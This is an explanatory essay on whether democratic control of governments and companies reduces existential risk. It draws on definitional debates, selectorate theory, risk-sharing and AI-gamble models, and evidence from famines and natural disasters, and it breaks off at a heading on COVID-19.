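# Does democratic control of political and economic power reduce existential risk?

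## What the question means and how it can be answered

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or tyranny from which humanity could never recover. Scholars began to study it as a distinct subject in the early 2000s. Most of them work on particular hazards, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. A smaller number study the people who make decisions about these hazards. Some of them argue that the danger grows when a few people can make major decisions without anyone else's consent, and shrinks as more people share control over governments and powerful companies. Others doubt that voters are competent to make such decisions, or think that elections push politicians to focus on the near future. Much of the disagreement depends on what "existential" and "democratic" mean, and on what could count as evidence about an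 event that has never happened.

### What counts as existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the first serious attempt at a definition. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. For example, a stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A disaster that kills a sizeable share of humanity but leaves recovery possible is a global catastrophe, not an existential one.

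In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". The bad future could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a form with little or no value.

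In a later paper, Bostrom (2013) defined humanity's potential as technological maturity, meaning the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Any failure to reach that level and stay there is then an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp, who both worked at the time in university institutes that study catastrophic risk, object to this in *Democratising Risk* (2021). On Bostrom's typology, they argue, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, as would a humanity that died in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would put those two outcomes in the same class. They also object to Ord's vaguer use of "potential". Ord would make the world safe first and leave the question of what our potential is to a later "Long Reflection", but they argue that we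 have to know what the potential is before we can say what threatens it. They concede that almost nobody wants extinction or a nuclear winter, and that people can work against those without a complete theory of the good, but agreement declines quickly beyond such cases.

The definition matters for democracy because it can determine whether a vote counts as averting an existential catastrophe or causing one. Suppose people everywhere decided, after long discussion, to give up further technological progress for good. That would be a catastrophe under a definition that includes failure to reach technological maturity, and Ord also lists a complete renunciation of progress among the "desired dystopias". Cremer and Kemp, however, think the field has been far too quick to rule out stopping dangerous technologies. Defining existential catastrophe as extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent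 tyranny, without reference to technological maturity, avoids settling that dispute in advance, though it still requires a judgement about what makes a regime a tyranny.

Once permanent tyranny counts as an existential risk, democracy and safety are partly linked by definition. Democratic control consists of the power to contest and reverse decisions, and almost nobody has that power under a tyranny that can never be removed. The claim that democracy protects us against permanent tyranny may therefore be uninformative, depending on how one reads it. Whether democracy now makes tyranny later less likely is a causal question that definitions can't answer. The Weimar Republic, for example, was a democracy, and it gave way to the Nazi regime. Democracy and extinction have no such link by definition, since an engineered virus would kill the citizens of a perfectly democratic world as readily as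 anyone else.

*Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of rival definitions by the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), lists as its case of tyranny an oppressive totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the whole world, so that most future people live in very poor conditions. A permanent undemocratic regime that gave its subjects good lives would not obviously be a catastrophe in this sense. Greaves also notes that people living just after a worldwide takeover could not know for certain that it was permanent, so if only the actual outcome counts, they could not yet say whether an existential catastrophe had occurred. Greaves still calls a definition by actual outcomes reasonable. But under that definition, helping somebody across the road would count as an existential catastrophe if it unforeseeably led to a permanent tyranny a century later. To avoid results like that,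 Greaves suggests, it may be more natural to ask how far an event lowers the *expected* value of the future. On either definition, anything that makes a lasting takeover less likely reduces existential risk.

### What counts as democratic control

People have democratic control over a decision to the extent that everyone it affects shares equally in the power to make it, contest it and reverse it. Cremer and Kemp borrow a similar idea from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who sees democracy as rule by the many, with their different outlooks. They have equal decision-making power and decide by combining discussion with some way of adding up preferences, such as a majority vote. Procedures can therefore be more or less democratic, and few are completely democratic or completely undemocratic.

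The degree of democracy can therefore vary from decision to decision within a single country. Americans elect their president, but the president alone can order a nuclear launch.

The philosophers J. Joseph Porter and Adam Gibbons, the main sceptics in this literature, use "democratic" more narrowly. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, they call a system democratic if it gives citizens equal political liberty, which roughly means equal and universal suffrage. They therefore count government by people drawn by lot as a non-democratic alternative, whereas on Landemore's scale a well-run assembly of randomly chosen citizens could plausibly rank above an elected parliament. So when Cremer and Kemp ask for citizens' assemblies in the name of democracy, and Porter and Gibbons suggest rule by lot as a possible improvement on democracy, they differ more in vocabulary than in substance.

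*Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) describes two common answers to who counts as "everyone it affects": all the people whose interests a decision affects, or all the people it binds. Extinction affects the interests of everyone alive, including foreigners, and apparently those of people not yet born. Philosophers dispute whether the unborn should be included, partly because our decisions change who will exist, which makes it hard to say that any particular future person has lost out. Even if only living people count, a national election gives a voice to a small fraction of those whose lives a dangerous policy puts at stake.

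Most defenders of democracy value it both for its own sake, as a fair way for equals to decide things, and for its results. Only the results bear on existential risk. Barrett and Schmidt report an argument by the philosopher John Halstead that, under nearly all major theories of democracy, we should use whichever procedure produces the better outcome when the stakes are very high. If Halstead is right, the effect of democracy on existential risk matters even to people who mainly care about fairness.

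Electoral democracy means that citizens choose their rulers in free elections with universal suffrage. Economic democracy means that workers, citizens or accountable public bodies have a say over firms, investment and technology alongside the owners. A country can have one without the other. The political philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice Porter and Gibbons criticize, held that every just society must have equal political liberty, but he left open whether it should have private or socialist ownership because the answer would depend on the country's history. In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib similarly treat markets and democratic institutions as separate, each with its own justification, though they defend the two together.

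Political and economic control may still influence each other. Barrett and Schmidt cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that economies open to broad participation tend to produce open politics, which in turn keeps the economy open. By the same argument, a small group that lives by extracting wealth from everyone else tends to capture the state too, which can lead to oligarchy even when elections work. This claim is about tendencies over long periods. It is a reason to study ownership alongside elections, but it doesn't justify treating a finding about one as a finding about the other.

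### Three claims

People who say that democracy reduces existential risk may mean any of these:

1. Existing democracies are safer than existing autocracies.
2. Making existing democracies more democratic would make them safer.
3. Some form of democracy is the safest possible system.

The question covers several claims, and none of them implies another. A country's first free election might greatly reduce existential risk, while its tenth citizens' assembly might have no effect or even increase the risk. Democracies might be safer than every existing autocracy but less safe than some system nobody has tried. The safest possible system could even be a democracy quite unlike today's, while today's democracies are no safer than their rivals.

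Cremer and Kemp argue mainly for more democracy, both in governments and in their own field. Most of their paper criticizes what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines the hope that humans will give rise to enhanced successors with the views that the best outcome contains the largest total of well-being and that effects on the very distant future matter most. They argue that few people hold this combination of values and that it is built into supposedly neutral definitions. They also object that researchers in this tradition study hazards one at a time and treat technological progress as unstoppable, and that fear of extinction could be used to justify emergency powers or mass surveillance, which are themselves dangerous. They propose separating the science of extinction from its ethics, bringing a wider range of people into the field, and putting policy proposals before deliberative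 assemblies and the wider public. They give three reasons: humanity's future is a common project, diverse groups judge better than narrow ones, and democratic procedures restrain extreme measures.

The evidence they cite supports two different claims. They point out that democracies prevent famines and are less prone to war, which is a reason to prefer existing democracies to existing autocracies. Their case for extending democracy further has to rest on other evidence, such as findings that votes for women made violent conflict less likely and that citizens who deliberate about climate change often become more concerned and readier to act.

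Porter and Gibbons deny that anyone knows democracy to be the safest possible system. They argue that voters are ignorant and irrational about politics and that elections reward short-termism (giving too little weight to the distant future), so societies should be free to experiment with systems that keep liberal rights but drop equal suffrage. They do not deny that today's democracies outperform today's autocracies, most of which are authoritarian regimes and so a low standard of comparison, and they concede that reforms could make democracies somewhat less short-sighted. They doubt that democracy "always" minimises the risk, and one could share this modest doubt while agreeing with most of what Cremer and Kemp recommend.

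Goldstein and Salib, who come closest to asserting what Porter and Gibbons doubt, argue that markets under democratic government are the best institutions for the far future, because democracies supply public goods, make peaceful redistribution credible, correct their mistakes and let people with different values compromise. But they judge institutions by social welfare in general, and the best system for welfare could still not be the best at avoiding extinction.

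### Evidence without a catastrophe

No one has observed an existential catastrophe, and an extinction would leave no one to study it. As Porter and Gibbons say, we cannot wait for a catastrophe to see which governments handle it best. Bostrom similarly notes that people learned to manage plagues, wars and industrial accidents by trial and error, which requires survivors who can try again. Researchers also cannot simply compare the size of the risk under different governments. Ord's well-known estimate puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, but it covers the whole world, and Cremer and Kemp see no clear way to check it. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence.

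Smaller disasters are the most plentiful source of evidence. Famines, earthquakes and epidemics strike countries with every kind of government, so researchers can compare how many people die under each. But these disasters differ from existential risks in ways that probably matter. Porter and Gibbons note that most existential risks are far off, individually improbable and hard to understand without technical knowledge. A famine is close and visible, and voters can punish the government that allowed it, which they could not do after an extinction. Visibility may help explain why democracies, by Cremer and Kemp's own account, prevent famine but not malnutrition, which is slower and makes less news. Such comparisons can show which governments protect people from visible dangers, but they are much weaker evidence about dangers that don't exist yet, such as a pathogen no laboratory has made.

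Wars are more closely related to existential risk, because a nuclear war might itself be an existential catastrophe. Democracies seem to fight less, especially with one another. But many scholars credit this peace to broadly liberal institutions rather than specifically democratic ones, and Porter and Gibbons rely on that doubt about democracy's role. There have also been many small wars but no nuclear exchange between great powers. A lower rate of ordinary wars is reassuring, but we can't infer from it how likely such an exchange is.

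Another method is to assess the quality of decisions in general, including how much voters know, how well governments plan, and how often they act on distant problems. Porter and Gibbons consider this the best method available, though far from definitive, and it does cover remote and complicated problems. There is little data, however. In 2022 Barrett and Schmidt knew of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, by the writer Roman Krznaric, who found a strong positive correlation between democracy and "intergenerational solidarity". Wealth could account for some of that correlation, since most rich countries are liberal democracies. A government that manages pensions and forests well may also still be careless about laboratory safety.

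Models are the only one of these substitutes that can be applied to systems nobody has tried. One well-known theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. Another model shows why a leader with a large winning coalition (the people whose support the leader needs to stay in office) will spend on goods that benefit everybody. These results are only as reliable as their assumptions. The theorem about majorities holds only if voters do better than chance, and nobody knows whether they do on an obscure technical hazard. Barrett and Schmidt observe that experts might not do much better, which could strengthen the argument for relying on a large and varied crowd.

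Comparisons between countries are therefore mostly evidence about whether existing democracies are safer than existing autocracies. They are evidence about further democratisation only where a country has extended the vote or handed a decision to its citizens. There is little besides theory about the safest possible system, which is why Porter and Gibbons want societies to experiment. But nobody could end an experiment in government if the new rulers found a way to stay in power permanently.

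## Who gains from a dangerous activity and who bears the risk

People who keep much of the profit from a dangerous activity but would suffer little of the damage have a reason to take risks that everyone else would refuse. This is one argument for wider control, and it applies even if rulers are neither stupid nor cruel.

Suppose an activity brings a total gain G but has a probability p of causing a disaster with a total loss L. Whoever decides receives a share b of the gain and bears a share c of the loss. A decider who cares only about their own expected payoff will go ahead if bG is larger than p × cL, which is the same as

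p < (b/c) × (G/L).

The public as a whole receives all the gain and bears all the loss, so for the public b and c both equal 1. The activity is then worthwhile only if p is below G/L.

Let G be 1 and L be 100. The public then accepts a risk of up to 1%. A decider who gets 1% of the gain and bears 0.1% of the loss accepts a risk of up to 10%. If the true probability is 5%, the public expects to lose 5 in order to gain 1, while the decider expects to lose 0.005 and gain 0.01. (This assumes that the gain arrives whether or not the disaster happens. If a disaster would wipe out the gain as well, the thresholds fall slightly, to about 0.99% and 9.1%.)

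The formula does not include the number of deciders. A dictator who took half of everything a country produced, and would lose half of whatever a disaster destroyed, would accept the same risk as the public. A majority of voters can have a b/c well above 1 if most of the damage would fall on a minority, on foreigners or on people not yet born. b/c can also be too low. A safety official who would be blamed for an accident, but gets no credit for a useful product, may block things the public would want. The case for democratic control is that as more of the affected people share in a decision, the deciders' combined shares of the gain and the loss both approach 1.

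Governments can also raise c without changing who decides. Goldstein and Salib treat harm to outsiders as an externality, a cost that the market price leaves out, and point to liability law, which makes companies pay for the damage they do. But nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. If it collects half of the gain in the example above, and its assets are worth 5 against a loss of 100, it will still accept a risk of up to 10%.

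### Why a leader with many supporters provides public goods

Political institutions partly determine whose gains and losses a leader has to consider. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes any political system by two numbers, the size of its selectorate (S) and the size of its winning coalition (W). The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. In a mass democracy it is the electorate, and in a one-party state it may be the party's members. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in office. It could be about half the voters in a democracy, or a small group of generals and colonels in a junta.

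The leader can spend the budget on private or public goods, and keeps whatever is left over. Private goods, such as bribes, monopolies and contracts for cronies, go only to members of the leader's coalition. Public goods, such as the rule of law or national defence, benefit everyone. A challenger offers a rival package, and the leader loses office if enough of the coalition defects and the challenger can put together a winning coalition. So the leader has to give supporters at least as much as they could expect from the challenger, and will want to do it as cheaply as possible.

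Suppose a leader has a budget of $1,000, and spending it all on a public good would give everyone in the country a benefit worth $20. A leader who needs ten supporters can instead pay them $100 each, which they would prefer. A leader who needs 100 supporters can pay them only $10 each, so they would prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each of them. The leader is equally selfish in each case, but paying every supporter the same amount costs more in total as their number grows, while a public good costs the same however many people enjoy it.

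*Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2019), a set of lecture slides from the University of Chicago, gives a simple version of the mathematics. Each supporter's well-being is x + ln g, where x is the private payment and g is the amount of the public good. If a unit of the public good costs k and the coalition has W members, the leader's best choice is g = W/k. Doubling the coalition therefore doubles the public good, as long as the budget is large enough.

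The size of the selectorate affects how much the leader can keep. Supporters who defect can't be sure that the challenger will want them after taking office. In the model, their chance of a place in the new coalition is W/S, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. In a party with a million members and a coalition of a thousand, that chance is one in a thousand, so supporters stay loyal in return for very little. In a democracy it is around one half, so the leader has to do more to keep them.

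The evidence for this theory is weaker than it first seemed. A 2003 book tested it on a wide range of outcomes, including economic growth, literacy and public health, and coalition size appeared to predict nearly all of them. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) found that the book's statistical method was meant to control for democracy but did not. When they corrected the method and recalculated 70 results, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another five were significant in the opposite direction. The book had estimated that life expectancy was nearly 13.5 years higher under the largest coalitions than under the smallest, a gap Clarke and Stone judged more than four times too large. According to the research index ScienceGate's summary of their reply, the team behind the theory accepted the criticism of their method but still held that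 coalition size predicts the supply of public goods.

A comparison within one country avoids part of this problem, because every district has the same national government. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, found that districts with small winning coalitions got more maize vouchers and road building, which they class as private goods. Districts with large coalitions got better access to health care and more electricity in homes. The districts may also differ in other ways. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), in *Political Life Cycles*, found that leaders provide fewer public goods the longer they stay in power, though coalition size had a larger effect. If that is right, replacing leaders regularly has some value whatever the size of the coalition.

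In Clarke and Stone's analysis, much of what the book had attributed to coalition size is due to democracy in general and to national income. They did not show that democracies provide fewer public goods than autocracies. For schools and doctors, it may not matter much which feature of democracy is responsible. It matters more for existential risk, because we can extend a finding about doctors to engineered viruses only if we know what produced it.

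### Safety as a public good

Protection from catastrophe is close to a pure public good. A government that prevents an engineered pandemic can't reserve the benefit for its supporters, and one person's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's. Selectorate theory predicts that leaders who depend on small coalitions will spend too little on this protection, because they can protect those few people more cheaply with, for instance, bunkers or private stocks of vaccine.

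Leaders with large coalitions may not spend enough on public goods either. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that selectorate theory's core assumptions do not clearly predict that leaders of more inclusive regimes will rely on public goods. They may instead provide club goods, which benefit one group and exclude others. For example, a government could build flood defences mainly in the districts that vote for it. A vaccine stockpile for one country's citizens is also a club good from the point of view of the rest of the world.

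Even if every country were perfectly democratic, countries could still spend too little on preventing worldwide catastrophes, because each receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and prevents expected losses of $100 billion across the world. The world as a whole should buy it. But a country that would suffer 5% of the losses gains only $5 billion, so its voters will refuse to fund the whole programme if they care only about themselves. A country that would suffer 20% of the losses gains $20 billion and should fund the whole programme if nobody else will, but it would still rather wait for another country to pay.

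The same problem affects dangerous technology. A country that keeps the whole gain from a technology and bears 4% of the possible loss has a b/c of 25, so it accepts 25 times as much risk as the world would. This would be true even if all its citizens had an equal say in the decision. Countries could narrow the gap by sharing costs or agreeing on limits, but each would still be tempted to let the others comply without doing so itself.

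### "Agents of Doom"

Luke Kemp, who wrote *Democratising Risk* with Cremer, argues that most catastrophic hazards arise from a mismatch between private benefits and public risks. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp 2023) calls the powerful producers of such hazards "Agents of Doom" and holds that they have also done much to block attempts at control. In an article quoted on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, Kemp traces nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to a single source, "secretive, unchecked, power". In the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he names the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry.

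The claim fits nuclear weapons well. Only nine states have them, ordinary people neither buy nor use them, and governments keep their war plans secret. Climate change is a harder test, because almost everyone burns fossil fuels or buys things made with them.

Kemp has a good deal of evidence even for climate change. Ten countries account for more than 75% of cumulative emissions. The fossil fuel industry funded scientists to confuse the public about climate research, set up fake community groups, and suppressed some of its own findings. Since the 1980s, Exxon has used an industry association to coordinate efforts to discredit the science and stop international climate policy. Franta (2018) argues that oil companies knew their products would warm the planet, calculated the likely consequences, and accepted the risk on everyone else's behalf without telling them. Franta compares this with the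 nuclear war plans that Daniel Ellsberg saw in the 1960s as an adviser to the US government. The oil companies are also a clear case of a high b/c, since they kept the profits while the damage spread across the world.

The emissions themselves are much less concentrated. Kemp cites estimates by the charity Oxfam that the richest 1% of people produced 15% of emissions between 1990 and 2015, and the richest 10% produced 52%. The other 90% therefore produced nearly half. The richest tenth is also a large group of more than half a billion people, including many with fairly ordinary jobs in rich countries, who benefited from cheap fuel. The ten countries with the largest cumulative emissions also have billions of inhabitants, and several of them, including the United States, are electoral democracies.

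Kemp could reply that most people would have been better off with less fossil fuel, even ignoring climate change. One estimate in the chapter attributes about 10.2 million deaths in 2012 to fine particles from burning it. If the public stood to gain from faster action, organised opposition would help to explain why so little happened. Even in democracies, a few companies with billions at stake can organise more easily than a large public whose members each have a little at stake. But people may still vote against a higher fuel price that would benefit them overall, especially if they would pay now and benefit later. The climate record supports the narrower claim that a few companies did a lot to delay the response to a hazard that hundreds of millions of consumers helped to create. Restraining those companies would have helped, but governments would still have had to persuade voters.

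### When the deciders would die too

Extinction seems different from other disasters because a ruler can't escape it. An oil executive can move to higher ground when seas rise, and a general in a bunker might survive a regional war, but everyone bears part of the loss in an extinction.

If we count only money, sharing the risk barely deters an owner. When eight billion people bear the loss equally, each bears one eight-billionth of it, so an owner who expects even a millionth of the gain still has a share of the gain 8,000 times their share of the loss (a b/c of 8,000). But another billion dollars adds little to the life of someone who already has ten billion, while death would take away everything. In terms of well-being, a rich ruler has about as much to lose as anyone else and less to gain from further consumption. This greatly narrows the gap between the ruler's interests and the public's,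 though private gain, overconfidence and appetite for risk can preserve some of it.

Some private gains lose their appeal more slowly than money does. A ruler who is already rich may still want power, fame or victory over a rival, and an ageing one may hope for medical technology that postpones death. A ruler who expects to be overthrown and killed anyway has little to lose from a gamble.

Overconfidence works differently, because the probability in the formula is the decider's own estimate. Someone who, like the public, would accept a risk of at most 1% will still go ahead with a project whose true risk is 10% if they believe it is 0.5%. People who think a project is safe are probably more likely to start it and lead it. The risk to their own lives does not make them more careful, because they think it is small.

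Finally, two people can agree about a gamble's odds and payoffs and still disagree about whether it is worth taking. How much this matters depends on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer.

### A public that might choose to gamble

The economist Charles Jones has modelled this choice for AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, but that each year of using it also carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Society has to choose how long to use it. Everybody gains equally and everybody would die together, so there is no conflict between rulers and public. A person who consumes an amount c has a well-being of

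u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) if γ is not 1, and

u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1.

Death counts as zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. γ measures risk aversion. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If γ is above 1, extra consumption loses value faster, and well-being can never exceed ū, however rich people become.

Society should keep using the AI as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction, or u(c)/(u′(c)c) < g/δ. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, g/δ is 10, so society should continue until that value has risen from six to ten. If γ is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold first, which takes 40 years and carries a total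 extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, consumption only has to grow by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4%. With a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is only 5, and society should not use the AI at all, even if γ is 1.

Jones also considers a one-off gamble in which society takes all the risk at the start and then grows at 10% a year forever instead of 2%. The table shows the largest total risk worth accepting.

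| Risk aversion (γ) | Gradual use, 1% risk a year | One-off gamble | One-off gamble if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the one-off gambles) | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The last column is much higher because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and even quite cautious people might risk a lot for that.

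These figures are illustrative, and Jones says the yearly risks are invented. In the model, a 10% chance that everybody dies counts as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider it worse, which would lower the risk they would accept. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Even so, it shows that a population with no conflict of interest might accept a one-in-four or greater chance of extinction. Democratic control can stop a few people from imposing a gamble that the rest reject, but it won't reliably stop a gamble that most people want to take.

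In the model, the value of life rises with consumption, so poor people should accept larger gambles than rich people with the same γ. Voters worldwide might therefore accept more risk than American voters, provided that the poor expected a share of the growth. The heads of AI companies, who are very rich, should be more cautious than the public if they are otherwise like everyone else.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) expect a few political leaders or heads of frontier AI companies to decide whether to accept the existential risk from AI, possibly under pressure from competitors. They think these people's careers and public appearances suggest an unusually low aversion to that risk. In their model, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, a planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 accepts up to a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction, while one with a risk aversion of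 1 accepts up to 45%. At 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certain death.

The size of that jump depends heavily on how they value life. At a risk aversion of 1.5, their assumptions imply that a year of life is worth more than 400 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. In Jones's model, raising risk aversion from near 1 to 2 lowers the acceptable one-off risk by a factor of about seven. In both models, a somewhat less risk-averse decision-maker would accept a much larger risk. It is harder to say whether the leaders in question are less risk-averse than the public, since careers and public appearances are weak evidence of how someone would weigh an existential risk.

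## Famine, disaster and collapse under different kinds of government

If selectorate theory is right, fewer people should die in disasters under leaders who depend on many supporters. Famines, earthquakes and epidemics are common enough for researchers to check this.

### Famine and the free press

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known claim of this kind, that no functioning democracy has ever suffered a famine. *Gimme Shelter* (Ahlbom and Povitkina, 2016) quotes a 1990 passage in which Sen called regular elections, free newspapers and freedom of speech "the real force behind the elimination of famines". A free press tells the government where people are going hungry, which officials in a dictatorship may be afraid to report. It also tells everyone else, and elections then give politicians a reason to act. A famine usually starves only a small part of the population, too few to win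 an election by themselves, so politicians have to fear that other voters will be appalled.

Sen mainly contrasted India with China during the Great Leap Forward. From 1958 the Communist Party forced Chinese farmers into communes and demanded enormous harvests. Local officials reported grain that did not exist, and the state took its share based on those reports. Party leaders who objected lost their posts, newspapers did not report the hunger, and the famine lasted about three years. Estimates of the deaths range from about 15 million to more than 40 million. India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947, although the Bengal famine killed two to three million people in 1943, under British rule.

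India and China differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show that elections and newspapers explain their different outcomes. A comparison within India is more informative because its states share a national government and constitution. Quiroz Flores and Smith (2012), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, report a finding by the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess that Indian state governments respond more to disasters where people have better access to information and where elections hold politicians more accountable. This finding fits both parts of Sen's mechanism.

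The claim that democracies *never* have famines is harder to defend. Critics point to the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments. Defenders can reply that these were not really famines, or that Malawi and Niger were not fully functioning democracies, but the more often they use such replies, the less informative the claim becomes. Most modern famines have also struck countries that were very poor, at war or both, and few such countries are democracies. A weaker claim, that a free press and elections make famine much less likely, survives these objections fairly well.

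This evidence covers only famine, though. Sen acknowledged that in the decades after the Great Leap Forward, ordinary death rates were lower in China than in India, because China did more to provide basic health care and food. A dictatorship may therefore be better than a democracy at reducing everyday deaths, even though it can also cause a catastrophe.

### Earthquakes, storms and floods

Earthquakes are a cleaner test than famines of how government affects disaster deaths, because instruments measure an earthquake's strength independently of the damage, and fault lines run through countries with very different incomes and governments. Plümper and Neumayer (2011), in *Earthquake Mortality and Damage*, argue that governments could in principle reduce earthquake deaths to almost zero, mainly by enforcing strict building codes. House buyers can't enforce these standards themselves, because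 nobody can tell from a finished building whether the builder met the highest standards.

A building code costs money now and may save nobody for decades, so every government is tempted to neglect it. Plümper and Neumayer think autocrats have less reason to resist, because the small elite they depend on lives in solid buildings or will accept compensation for its losses. In corrupt countries, even a strict code may be useless, since builders can pay inspectors to ignore violations.

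In *Earthquake propensity and the politics of mortality prevention*, Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper (2011) tested this argument on earthquakes between 1960 and 2005. After controlling for an earthquake's strength and location, they found fewer deaths in countries where earthquakes are a frequent danger, which have more reason to prepare. Poor countries responded less to this danger than rich ones, as did corrupt regimes and autocracies with weakly institutionalized ruling parties (roughly, parties that depend on their leader rather than on lasting rules). In the working-paper version, younger democracies also responded less than older ones. An autocracy with a well-institutionalized party might therefore protect people better than a new democracy.

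Income also has a large effect on disaster deaths, apart from the type of government. Plümper and Neumayer list the four deadliest earthquakes since 1950 as Tangshan in 1976, the Indian Ocean in 2004, Sichuan in 2008 and Haiti in 2010, all of which struck fairly poor regions. Tangshan and Sichuan are in China, a one-party state, but Indonesia, which suffered most of the deaths in 2004, had just held its first direct presidential election, and Haiti had an elected president.

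Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, compared annual deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021), a review of later research, reaches the same conclusion about democracy and the quality of government, and finds that corruption makes countries more vulnerable.

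Quiroz Flores and Smith tested whether selectorate theory explains the pattern, using 5,157 observations, each covering one country in one year, and comparing countries in the same region and year. They conclude that fewer people die in disasters where leaders depend on large coalitions, but their estimates suggest that this is true mainly in richer countries. For a country of ten million people with an average number of disasters and an income of $11,000 a head, the coefficients imply about a quarter fewer deaths under the largest coalition than under the smallest. At $1,600 a head, close to the sample average, they imply slightly more deaths, though the difference is probably too small to be meaningful. Democracies seem to use extra wealth to make people safer, but poor democracies have little wealth to use this way.

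When Quiroz Flores and Smith compared each country only with itself at other times, the link between coalition size and deaths disappeared. They attribute this to how rarely political institutions change within a country, and the link returned when they used a method designed for slow-changing variables. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also means that most of the evidence comes from comparing different countries, and long-lived democracies differ from other countries in many ways besides their elections.

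### Do leaders pay for disaster deaths?

The theory requires leaders to fear losing office if they let people die. Quiroz Flores and Smith also tested this, using data on 1,111 leaders in office between 1961 and 2004. They estimate that 10,000 disaster deaths nearly double a democratic leader's risk of removal but hardly change an autocrat's. Five disasters in which nobody dies raise an autocrat's risk by about 20% but reduce a democratic leader's by about 7%, presumably because they give the democratic leader a chance to look competent.

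Quiroz Flores and Smith argue that disasters are a problem for autocrats because they bring angry people together in camps, where it is easier to organise a protest. An autocrat may therefore care more about dispersing survivors than about saving them, since "dead people cannot revolt". When Cyclone Nargis struck Burma in 2008, the military government did not evacuate people beforehand, and within a week soldiers were forcing survivors out of makeshift camps, schools and monasteries.

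The statistical evidence for this contrast is weaker than it sounds. Deaths have a statistically significant effect on the survival of democratic leaders and no significant effect on that of autocrats, but in the main model the *difference* between the two effects is not significant. The data are compatible with either a large or a small difference.

### Democracy or a competent state?

Many of the countries that protect people well are democratic, rich, peaceful and competently run, so it is hard to tell which of these features protects people. In *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding*, Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues tried to separate some of them. They tested how well different political indicators predicted deaths from 2,225 floods between 2000 and 2018, after accounting for each flood's severity, the number of people exposed and local development. Armed conflict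 was consistently the best predictor. Countries with accountable and effective governments also had fewer deaths, but the indicators of accountability and effectiveness overlap so much that their ranking changed with the details of the model.

Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* that average flood deaths would fall by nearly half if every country matched New Zealand's peace, competent administration and democracy, so we can't credit the whole reduction to democracy. The researchers also praise Bangladesh for investing in early warnings and evacuating millions of people before Cyclone Amphan in 2020, and they credit its capable and accountable institutions. But Bangladesh's ruling party had won almost every seat in the 2018 election amid widespread allegations of fraud, so the country's disaster service may have been capable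 without its government being very accountable.

The political scientists Ahlbom and Povitkina argue that democracy and competent government need each other to protect people from disasters. Elections and a free press create demand for warning systems and shelters, and an honest, capable administration supplies them. In their data, disasters affect fewer people in more democratic countries only where institutions are good. Where institutions are bad, disasters seem to affect more people in democracies than in autocracies. This may partly be because democracies count victims more fully, since the data cover people affected rather than deaths, and a free press makes it harder to ignore people who lost their homes. But the general pattern fits Quiroz Flores and Smith's estimates for rich and poor countries.

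Porter and Gibbons doubt that democratic institutions best explain why today's democracies outperform today's autocracies. The evidence on disasters gives them some support, but it doesn't show that democracy is irrelevant. A country can have an honest administration partly because voters and journalists have spent decades exposing corrupt officials. A study that controls for the quality of administration then removes part of democracy's effect, while a study that doesn't may attribute to democracy outcomes that have other causes.

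### Counting deaths from COVID-19

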